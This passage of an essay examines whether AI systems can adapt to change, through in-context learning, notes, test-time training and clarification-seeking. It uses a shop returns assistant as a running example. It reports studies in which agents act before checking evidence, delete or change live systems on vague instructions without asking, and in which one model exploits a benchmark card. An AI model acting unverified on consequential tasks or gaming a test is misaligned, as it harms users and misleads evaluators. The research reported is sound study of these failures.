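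P(change) = 0.01 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.01 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ).

This gives 16% after one rejection, 78% after two and 99% after three. Three rejections are almost conclusive here, although they barely affect the average. The calculation assumes that unrelated failures are independent, which would be false if the payment system had broken down. A successful refund on an 8-day-old purchase would help to rule out a breakdown.

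As in the Bayesian account of in-context learning, the starting estimate matters. If it were 1 in 10,000, three rejections would raise the probability of a change to only 41%, but a fourth would raise it to 93%. Even a very confident assistant should notice the change after four failed refunds, if all four are in the same context window.

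## Keeping what was learned after the context is gone

After four failed refunds, the returns assistant may have inferred that the shop has shortened its return period. When the conversation ends, the software clears the context window, and the assistant goes back to assuming a 30-day limit for the next customer. A critic can therefore accept that models learn from their context and still object that the learning doesn't last.

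### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, is the best-known critic of this kind. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in September 2025, Sutton believes that language models cannot learn on the job without a new architecture, and that a system that could do so would not need a separate training phase, just as animals don't.

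Sutton was blunter in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 conversation about the company he founded with Javed, a former student. When the interviewer suggested that assistants already remember things about users and learn in context, he replied, "Their weights never change." He thinks the world is so much more complicated than any mind that whatever a system knows is a rough approximation. In his view, the system has to keep adjusting this approximation to the part of the world it is in, and nobody can do that for it in advance. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* outlines his proposed design, in which every component keeps learning.

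Javed conceded that new context changes a model's state and that the model uses this state in its next prediction. He wanted more than this, though, and gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. They have to replace a way of moving that worked for 20 years with a new skill, which would be hard to do by reading notes.

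A related argument is that language models could not acquire this kind of learning from their training text, because pretraining teaches them to imitate. Suppose developers train a transformer to imitate a neural network that is teaching itself an arcade game, using a record of the network's moves over a million weight updates. The transformer may learn to play as the network did at any stage. But to keep improving as the network would, it would have to reproduce the effects of a very long series of weight updates in its activations, while its own weights stayed fixed. If no transformer of practical size can do this, a model with fixed weights might be able to imitate an expert but unable to reproduce the 20 years of learning that made the person an expert.

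The argument allows for short stretches of learning, since von Oswald and colleagues showed that attention can reproduce a few steps of gradient descent. The limit on such learning is a matter of judgement, and nobody has proved that it is low. The argument also applies only to a frozen network working by itself. If other software collects the model's experience and trains the weights on it, the learning comes from that training and not from imitation.

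### How much a long context can hold

In early 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Patel a more cautious view than the one sometimes attributed to him, that longer contexts will make such training unnecessary. He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought that this, together with the broad knowledge models get from training, "may just be enough" for AI at the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't sure. He also said that Anthropic was working on several ideas for continual learning, including longer contexts, and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

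Amodei's main evidence was programming. A new employee might take six months to get to know a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context window and start work. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of what earlier workers learned. His video editors spend months developing a sense of his taste and his audience's, most of which is never written down. Amodei expected a future model to study past edits, read viewers' comments and ask questions. They disagreed mainly about how many jobs leave enough of a record for this to work.

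A rough calculation supports Amodei's remark that a million tokens can be "days of human learning". A million tokens is about 670,000 words, which would take 45 hours to read at 250 words a minute. That is a working week, so six months of reading would need about 26 million tokens. Standard attention would make about 676 (26²) times as many comparisons for six months as for one week.

Amodei called long contexts an engineering problem. In *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention*, McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026) argue that ordinary attention cannot handle a lifetime of context on fixed hardware. They would replace the growing store of keys and values with a network of constant size that trains on the tokens as they arrive. They acknowledge that existing versions either store too little or take too much computation to update.

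### Why developers freeze the weights

The obvious alternative is to train the model every night on what happened during the day. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that new training can erase what a network learned earlier. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 4 + 1, until it got all of them right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2. According to a 1999 review by Robert French, accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, 1% after ten rounds, and zero after 15.

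McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and many researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. They also simulated an older experiment in which people learned pairs of words and then learned new partners for the same first words. The people still recalled about half of the original pairs, while the network lost nearly all of them.

A network with only two weights can show why this happens. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose it should give 1 for input A, (1, 1), and 0 for input B, (1, 0). If it starts with both weights at zero and trains on A, each weight rises to 0.5. If it then trains only on B, w₁ falls to 0, while w₂ stays at 0.5 because B's second number is 0. The output for A is now 0.5 instead of 1. The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would fit both inputs perfectly, but training on B alone can't raise w₂ to 1.

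One remedy is to penalise changes to the old weights. If the training on B minimises

½w₁² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 0.5)²,

then w₁ settles at 0.5λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0, the network gets B right and is off by 0.5 on A. With λ = 1, it is off by 0.25 on each. With a very large λ, it keeps A and never learns B. The penalty only moves the error from one input to the other, which is a simple case of what researchers call the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

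Mixing A back into the training, which is called rehearsal, would remove both errors. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) reports that rehearsal became the dominant way to limit forgetting. It requires keeping the old examples and paying to train on them again, and for a large language model those examples include much of the internet.

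Remembering everything would not be ideal either. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) calculate how long a new task must last before conflicting old knowledge does more harm than good. An imperfect old habit may be better than starting from scratch on a short task, but on a long one its lasting bias outweighs the benefit of the head start. The returns assistant should keep its grammar and polite tone but stop applying the 30-day limit, except to customers who bought under the old promise.

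Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". His cure gives every weight its own learned step size, so a new example barely changes most weights. It also keeps adding units with random weights, so the network can keep learning. Javed doubts that developers could apply these methods without training a new model from scratch. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports that Sutton considers the Oak design still out of reach because it depends on algorithms that learn continuously without forgetting, so his cure is better described as a research plan.

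Developers have other reasons to freeze weights. One set of weights can serve every customer, and the computer can process many customers' requests together. A separate version for each shop would lose much of that efficiency and would need new training whenever the developer released a better model. The programming tool Cursor does update the weights of its autocomplete model, but Javed understands that it uses large batches of data from many users, so one user has little chance of teaching it anything specific. Frequent updates would also make a model easier to corrupt. If the returns assistant trained on every conversation, a few customers who insisted on a 90-day limit might change its answers to everybody else.

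### Notes and summaries

Stored notes avoid these problems because they don't change the weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a model might use them to learn on the job. After finishing a task, the model writes a few short notes that go into every future context window, and longer documentation that stays on disk until the model needs it. Summarizing a conversation that has outgrown the window works in much the same way, since in both cases a later copy of the model has access only to what the earlier one wrote down.

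Writing a useful note for a fresh copy of the model is hard. The model has to identify which information came from the current context, because the fresh copy will already have everything in the weights. It also has to predict how the fresh copy will interpret the note. "Refund on 21-day-old jacket rejected" is accurate but nearly useless. "Refunds on purchases over 17 days old have failed since September; ask staff for the current limit" would save the next assistant four failed refunds. Models also misuse notes. According to the post, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 tends to bring up a stored note even when it is irrelevant.

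The post suggests that developers train this skill directly by scoring a model partly on how well a fresh copy does with its notes. Some of the later tasks should be unrelated to the first, so that models learn when to ignore a note. The score should also penalize long notes, because space would otherwise run out. If a model has a million-token window, reserves half for the current task, and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each of ten tasks a day, it fills the other half in 50 days. The post predicts that the next release of the model will take over the notes and compress them.

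A single note would be enough to record the shop's new limit, and staff could read, correct or delete it. Notes are less suited to a skill like that of Patel's video editors. Dorovatas and colleagues warn that a store of notes either grows indefinitely or loses important details when compressed, and that a frozen model cannot adapt to a fundamental change however good its notes are. The evidence on today's note-keeping software is also mixed. On Continual Learning Bench, a plain record of everything that had happened did better than the memory systems.

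### Training on the input

Test-time training puts what the model has learned into the weights. It has four steps:

1. Choose a loss that doesn't require anybody to supply the right answers. For text, this is usually the loss from pretraining, −Σₜ ln P(tokenₜ₊₁ | token₁, …, tokenₜ), which measures how badly the model predicts each next token of the input.
2. Take one or more gradient steps on some of the weights, Wₛ ← Wₛ − η∇L, and leave the others as they are.
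3. Answer the user's question with the updated weights.
4. Discard the update, or keep it for the next input.

In the earlier line-fitting example, gradient descent stored the slope as a weight, while attention made the same prediction from the examples alone. If the examples leave the context window, attention can no longer make that prediction, but the stored slope still gives the right answer.

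This benefit lasts only if the system keeps the update. Bansal and colleagues' method for improving a model's queries is meant for one long input at a time. Discarding the update after each input prevents forgetting from building up, but the next customer then gets the original model. Such methods help with long contexts but do not address Sutton's complaint.

End-to-end test-time training, which Tandon, Dalal and colleagues introduced in December 2025, also deals with long contexts. The model's attention covers only the most recent tokens. As it reads, it takes gradient steps that compress the earlier text into the weights of some of its feed-forward layers. The original training includes this process, so the model starts from weights that such steps are likely to improve. In tests of a model with 3 billion weights, predictions improved with longer inputs as much as they did for a model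 with full attention, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text, so it might preserve the general drift of a shop's correspondence and lose an order number.

In 2025, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues published self-adapting language models (SEAL), a method designed so that a model keeps its updates. The model reads a passage, writes its own training material about it, such as a list of implications, and then trains on that material. Reinforcement learning rewards it for material that leads to better answers. The researchers tested a model with 7 billion weights on questions about passages that were no longer in its context window. It got 33.5% right after training on the passages alone and 47.0% after training on material it had learned to write. But the model still gradually got worse on earlier passages as the researchers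 applied one update after another.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare today's models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who remember their distant past and the last few minutes but form no new long-term memories. They describe a transformer as having only two speeds of change, with attention that responds to every token and feed-forward weights that never change during use. Their model, HOPE, adds weights that change at speeds in between. The more often these weights change, the sooner they lose what they learned, but the lost knowledge can be partly recovered from the slower ones. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results in tests that included learning a new language and answering questions about new documents. These tests are a proof of concept and don't establish that such a model could work for years without losing abilities it still needs.

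Dorovatas and colleagues propose a similar division of labour. The system would store new facts outside the model and use them through in-context learning. Occasionally, when no one was using it, the system would replay what it had stored and train the model's weights on the general lessons.

### Which method suits which change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) compared eight ways of updating a model. The main comparisons all used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, without reasoning. Two methods changed only text. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions after analysing its mistakes, and ACE keeps the "playbook" of lessons from Continual Learning Bench. Four trained the weights, including SDFT, which trains on new examples while pulling the model towards its own earlier predictions, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several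 answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The last two compressed text, one into a small trained block of keys and values (Cartridges) and the other into temporary updates of the weights.

| What changes | Did well | Did badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The subject: using software tools, then finance, then biology | SDFT ended at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
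| Particular facts, from monthly copies of Wikipedia | GEPA reached 24% on changed facts; GRPO gained up to 6.2 points | Both compression methods stayed close to the untrained model |
| A slow, noisy trend: share prices after annual reports, 2015–2020 | SDFT reached about 62% on later years; Cartridges stayed at 55–58% | GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on later years |

The same features help a method in one row and hurt it in another. SDFT stays close to its earlier predictions, so it avoids forgetting a subject and can pick up a faint trend over several years, but it is slow to update when a fact changes. GRPO works when the score reliably shows which answers were right. Share prices move for reasons that are not in a company's report, so GRPO often reinforced lucky answers. GEPA can write a new fact straight into the instructions, but it can just as easily add financial advice that suits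 one year and misleads in the next.

Harrington and colleagues liken learning changed facts to the frame problem, because a learner has to decide which of its beliefs an event has made false. SDFT seemed to fail badly at this in their first test, where its accuracy on unchanged facts fell from about 30% to 15%. But many of the supposed changes were only edits to the format of a Wikipedia page. When the researchers removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers, SDFT no longer lowered accuracy on unchanged facts, but it did not learn the changed ones either. GRPO scored about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with roughly 0.17 for the untrained model.

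The differences between methods are therefore less certain than the table suggests. Each of the original Wikipedia tests had only 50 changed facts, and each year of the share-price test had only 50 company reports, so a gain of a few points could easily be chance. The pattern is still plausible. For the shop, it suggests putting a new return period in the instructions, where it takes effect at once, and perhaps training the model on a gradual shift in what customers complain about.

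In a fourth test, Harrington and colleagues had agents carry out chains of tasks in an imitation of Gmail, where each step depended on the results of the last. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger model's successful attempts, rather than on its own experience, raised its success rate from zero to 40%, but it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

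### Practice at a board game

All these tests used fairly small models. For the largest commercial models, the best evidence about learning from practice comes from Epoch AI's use of *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game. One session of the part that Epoch AI uses takes an experienced player two to four hours. The models' weights stay fixed and their context windows fill up several times per game, so they have to rely on summaries and their own notes to carry lessons forward.

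Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that scores stayed flat over up to 30 games. The models achieved far fewer objectives than an expert, who had achieved 20 of the 21. They kept making the same mistake with fatigue, which uses up a player's cards and so shortens each day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took on 2.1 units of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few different decks, although most of their games were free practice. A written guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes could not have been the whole problem.

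By October, newer models were learning. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures this by comparing two sets of runs. In one, a model plays eight practice games and then two that count. In the other, it plays only the two that count. The gain is the difference between the best scores:

learning = best of two after practice − best of two without practice.

Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. In July, the gains had been close to zero or negative. Epoch AI also reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned it because it let players skip much of what the test was meant to measure.

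The gains are evidence against the idea that notes can preserve facts but not skill. The method of carrying lessons forward was nearly the same in July and October, so better models seem to have made better use of it, as *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted. Sutton could reply that five objectives over eight practice games is modest learning, and that a person keeps improving for years. Epoch AI has little evidence on that point. It tried runs of 18 games but dropped them in September because the extra practice made little difference, and by then it had tested few of the models that learn well from ten games.

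### A model that keeps changing

Context and training may also work better together than alone. In a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan proposed that in-context learning can reduce forgetting. If a model can tell from its context which task it is doing, training can change how it does that task without changing how it does others.

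This is another reason for the shop to state in each training example which policy was in force. Training on questions and September's answers without the policy would overwrite the 30-day rule, and the customer who bought her jacket on 16 August might lose the 30 days the shop promised her. Chan's talk presented new experiments on this hypothesis, but the abstract doesn't give their results.

Her other point was about what happens if continual learning succeeds. Many methods of testing a model and making it safe assume that its weights will stay as they were when the developer tested it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's assistant updates its weights ten times a day, and that each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault. After 30 days, the chance of at least one such fault is

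1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

The shop would have tested only the version it started with. Repeating the tests after every update would be expensive, and if each shop's copy learned from its own customers, people could learn little about one copy by testing another.

New context can also make a tested model behave badly, so fixed weights don't guarantee safety. But if a bad note causes the trouble, the staff can find and delete it, whereas they can't read a change to the weights in the same way. To undo a bad change, they could go back to an earlier version of the model, but they would first have to know when the fault appeared, and they would lose everything the assistant had learned since then.

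## Situations that leave no trace in the input

Long contexts, notes and nightly training can preserve only information that has reached the system. Suppose two clothes shops share a returns assistant, and a customer writes, "May I return a jacket I bought 20 days ago?" Of the people who send this message, 70% bought from the shop that allows returns for 30 days and 30% from the shop that allows 14. If nothing in the context window shows which shop it was, the assistant receives the same input from both groups. A function gives the same output for the same input, so a fixed yes or no will be wrong for one group.

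The assistant could instead vary its answer at random. If it says yes with probability q, its chance of being right is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This is highest when q is 1, so the best policy is to say yes every time and be right 70% of the time. An assistant that said yes to 70% of customers, to match the proportions, would be right only 58% of the time. More generally, if x is the input and y the correct answer,

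accuracy ≤ Σₓ P(x) · max P(y | x),

where the maximum is over all possible answers. Training can bring a model up to this limit by teaching it which answer is more common, but no amount of training or extra layers can take it any higher.

People face the same limit. A clerk who had only the customer's sentence on a slip of paper could do no better than 70%, whatever her body, needs and upbringing. A real clerk does better because she remembers which shop she works in and can look at the notice by the till or ask the customer for a receipt. Stored notes give an AI assistant a kind of memory, but it also has to look for information and ask questions when it should.

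### When a question is worth its cost

The limit applies when the model has to answer immediately. If it outputs a question instead, the customer's reply becomes part of the next input. An assistant with fixed weights that always responds to this message with "Which shop did you buy it from?" can then give every customer the right answer.

Questions take up people's time, so an assistant shouldn't ask about everything. If its best guess has a probability e of being wrong, a mistake costs M, and a check that would settle the matter costs c, it should check when

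eM > c.

Suppose a wrong decision costs £60 and interrupting the staff costs £2. With two shops and nothing in the input to tell them apart, a guess has a 0.3 chance of being wrong and costs 0.3 × £60 = £18 on average, so interrupting the staff is well worth it.

The single shop that cut its limit in September is a harder case, because nothing in the message looks incomplete. But the assistant can know that shops sometimes change their rules. If it puts the chance of an unannounced change at 1%, guessing costs 60p on average. Looking up the policy is then easily worthwhile if it costs a penny, though interrupting someone to ask is not. Routine checks like this can catch a change that left no trace in the input.

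### Do models ask?

Models can often tell that a question is ambiguous but answer it anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. They also called many clear questions ambiguous, so these figures overstate how well they could tell the difference. When the models simply had to answer, even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved documents made them ask even less, so a returns assistant that has just retrieved an out-of-date policy may be less likely to ask the customer for the missing details.

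These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a wrong answer to a quiz question does little harm. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could delete files and change running services. They wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 tasks, keeping the files and the correct action the same. One version might name the branch of code to delete, while another might refer to it only as "the old one". Among runs in which the agent acted, the share in which it did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the target exactly to 8.6% when it described the target most vaguely.

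The agents asked for clarification in between 1.7% and 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and its harness (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context). One model asked in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another. The agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). By the rule eM > c, a larger M should have made them much more careful.

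Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask questions when the target is missing because they can see the candidates and check which one the user means, whereas danger alone gives them no particular question to ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 20,160 runs. They made the goal, background information or constraints of 48 tasks ambiguous or missing. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and obeyed the original constraints, including any the researchers had removed.

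With full instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded. With the constraints missing, 77.5% finished the task but none succeeded. This resembles the two-shop problem, since a user who forbids access to certain files and a user who doesn't mind could send the same request. It would be unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule it had never seen, but some of the rules protected private profiles and credentials, which a careful person might have asked about before opening.

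Across all the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and 26.6% in a fourth. Nobody replied, so Huang and colleagues used the same system's results with full instructions to estimate how much a reply would have helped. By that estimate, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Agents seldom asked about constraints because they could carry on without knowing them.

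An agent that can look things up sometimes still needs to ask the user. For example, it can find a shop's returns policy by searching, but not whether a customer would prefer a refund or a larger size. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as a time period or a technical term from questions for three research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Most often, the agents gave no sign of noticing the omission. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their citations supported their claims about as well as before, but the reports met fewer of the user's original requirements.

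### How often people ask

Asking few clarification questions is not always a fault. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues in which one person told another what to build in Minecraft. Only 3.1% of utterances were clarification questions. When a phrase such as "the previous one" could mean two things, the builders almost never asked. They placed a block and waited for a correction. They were more likely to ask about the task, such as whether to repeat a pattern on the other side. Language models asked more about ambiguous phrases and less about the task.

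The builders' habit makes sense because moving a block takes seconds, but it would be expensive at a returns desk, where the shop may never recover a wrong refund. Models can also ask too much. In tests described in *LHAW* (2026), an AI judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs.

Developers can train better judgement about when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructions alone made models either ask about every query or ask vague questions. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

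reward = ln P(correct answer | with reply) − ln P(correct answer | without reply).

If a customer bought from the 14-day shop, asking which shop she used could raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to nearly 1, for a reward of about 1.2. Asking "Could you tell me more?" gets no reward if her reply doesn't identify the shop. A separate reward trains the model when to ask.

Another trained system, *CLEAT* (2026), asked a clarifying question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of all cases. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions about programming tasks matched GPT-5's performance while asking fewer questions, an average of 3.0 instead of 5.1. The low rates of asking in other studies therefore look more like habits from training than a limit on what networks can do.

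### Do agents look before they act?

The most relevant test for a returns desk is in *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026). In one example, an agent must establish that a particular charge is a duplicate and that the customer is eligible before refunding it. Looking up a different charge for the same amount doesn't count. The researchers checked the order of events as well as the result, so an agent that happened to refund the right charge without checking first still failed.

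In tasks that called for a single action, the agents that acted did so too early in 37.0% to 66.9% of cases, depending on the set-up. The figure was 38.8% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own harness and 45.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's. These set-ups were much better at judging evidence they were given than at fetching it. They were right 100% and 97.2% of the time when they acted after gathering the evidence, and at least 96% of the time when they only had to say whether a proposed action should go ahead.

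Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the tasks. Three agents, all running other models, still acted about half the time. They became more cautious when the person making the request assured them that the record was fine, and one agent acted in only 6 of the 43 tasks instead of 23. An assurance they couldn't verify seems to have drawn their attention to the missing record.

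Looking also does little good unless the agent uses what it sees. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, hid complete solutions in the files of agents working on computer tasks. In one set of tasks, the agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. An agent might ignore a solution to avoid cheating. But one model opened the solutions more than three times as often with high reasoning effort as with low, which suggests that inattention was partly responsible.

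Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, found that an explicit task could even make models less likely to read the records they were given. They gave ten mostly small models the records of public services, such as a hospital's staffing plans. With open instructions such as "Do what you want", the models read the records in 96.9% of runs and produced something in 18.7%. When told to write a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only half. A summary that only listed file names would be of little use to a hospital.

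One likely reason is that developers train agents to finish quickly. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) concludes that agents know too little about their surroundings mainly because they explore too little, rather than because they forget what they find. The strongest models in these studies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are no longer the best available, and newer ones may check more often.

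### Bodies, needs and unwritten practice

Dreyfus and Dreyfus would not have expected better habits of looking and asking to be enough. According to premise 5, only shared needs, a body and a culture can supply the missing sense of context. This premise combines the claims that bodies give people information, that needs determine what matters to them, and that nobody can write down everything people know how to do. Defenders of language models have several replies, but each answers only part of the premise.

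| Reply | Bodies supply information | Needs determine what matters | Practice cannot be written down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text records much of human practice | Covers what people usually see and feel, but not the present scene | Covers what people say they care about | Largely answers it where practice leaves records |
| Images and sensors add input | Answers it for whatever the sensors cover | Leaves it untouched | Helps if the recordings show people at work |
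| Training on human judgements adds a sense of what is appropriate | Leaves it untouched | Partly answers it | Helps, because people can recognise a good answer without being able to state a rule |

The claim about information is the easiest to answer. A system that can look up the return period doesn't need eyes to read a notice. Schuering and Schmid (2024), in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, give the example of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which can use the phone's location and live data to answer a question about traffic. They accept this as a degree of contextual awareness, and it requires no body. Training text alone cannot supply such current information. Millière and Buckner describe the view that training text gives a model an indirect causal link to the world, because people who dealt with real things wrote it. That link may be enough for the word "jacket" to refer to jackets, but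 it doesn't connect the model to a notice posted after training.

Having a body is still an advantage, because someone has to choose an assistant's sensors and databases in advance and may leave something out, whereas a clerk sees the notice just by walking past it. The philosopher John Haugeland, whom Schuering and Schmid cite, went further, claiming that what is relevant depends on the human situation and that intelligence resides in a body's dealings with the world. Adding cameras doesn't answer that claim. The sociologist Harry Collins, whom they also cite, thought Dreyfus paid too much attention to the physical form of computers and too little to social interaction. If Collins was right, conversations with staff might help the assistant more than a robot body would.

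Martin and Williams have the best reply to the claim about unwritten practice. Dreyfus argued that expert chess players rely on know-how they cannot turn into rules, and that programmers would therefore never capture it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, partly avoided the problem by storing 700,000 grandmaster games. In a position from one of these games, it could favour a move that strong players had often chosen and won with, without anyone having to explain why the move was good. Martin and Williams call these records "a material sedimentation of human intelligence" and see Deep Blue's use of them as an early relative of the large language model.

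This also weakens Schuering and Schmid's argument that developers cannot build abilities they cannot put into words. Developers can build such an ability if people who have it leave enough examples. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because its notation records every move completely. A shop's records, by contrast, may show that a clerk accepted a late return but not that the customer was in tears. Martin and Williams also regard ChatGPT as part of a partnership in which people choose the training text and write the prompts. A human partner can supply whatever the input would otherwise lack, so the success of such partnerships is weak evidence of what the machine could do alone.

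Schuering and Schmid conclude that AI has not fully disproved Dreyfus, because systems display common sense and similar abilities "in an almost imposter-type way". If they mean only that the machine lacks real understanding, this has little bearing on whether it adapts, since an imposter who gave suitable answers in every new situation would have adapted. They also suggest that people can reinterpret a rule when they meet an unfamiliar problem, and researchers can test whether AI systems differ from people in this.

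The claim about needs is the hardest to answer. It is partly too strong, because a vet can learn what matters to a fish without sharing its needs. But the vet has needs of her own, and a defender of Dreyfus could say that she understands the fish's needs by analogy with hers. Training a model on people's rankings of its answers gives it a substitute for needs. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that this training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, which predicting the next word alone seems not to do. If so, the model acquires a standard beyond producing plausible text, but it still has nothing at stake.

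People also sometimes approve of answers that don't meet their needs. Su and Cardie suggest that models fail to express uncertainty because training rewards answers that look helpful. A rater comparing two replies to the customer with the jacket may prefer a friendly yes over a reply that asks which shop she used, especially if the rater never learns that the yes was wrong.

Needs may matter most because they give an agent a reason to check. A clerk who once had to explain a wrong refund to her manager will probably look at the policy next time, even if nothing in the customer's request suggests that it has changed. The agents in the study by Lin and colleagues often could have checked but didn't before acting. But the systems that learned to ask did so through training, without acquiring a body or anything to lose. A developer could likewise penalise an assistant for every refund it issued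 without checking the current policy, even if the refund was correct.
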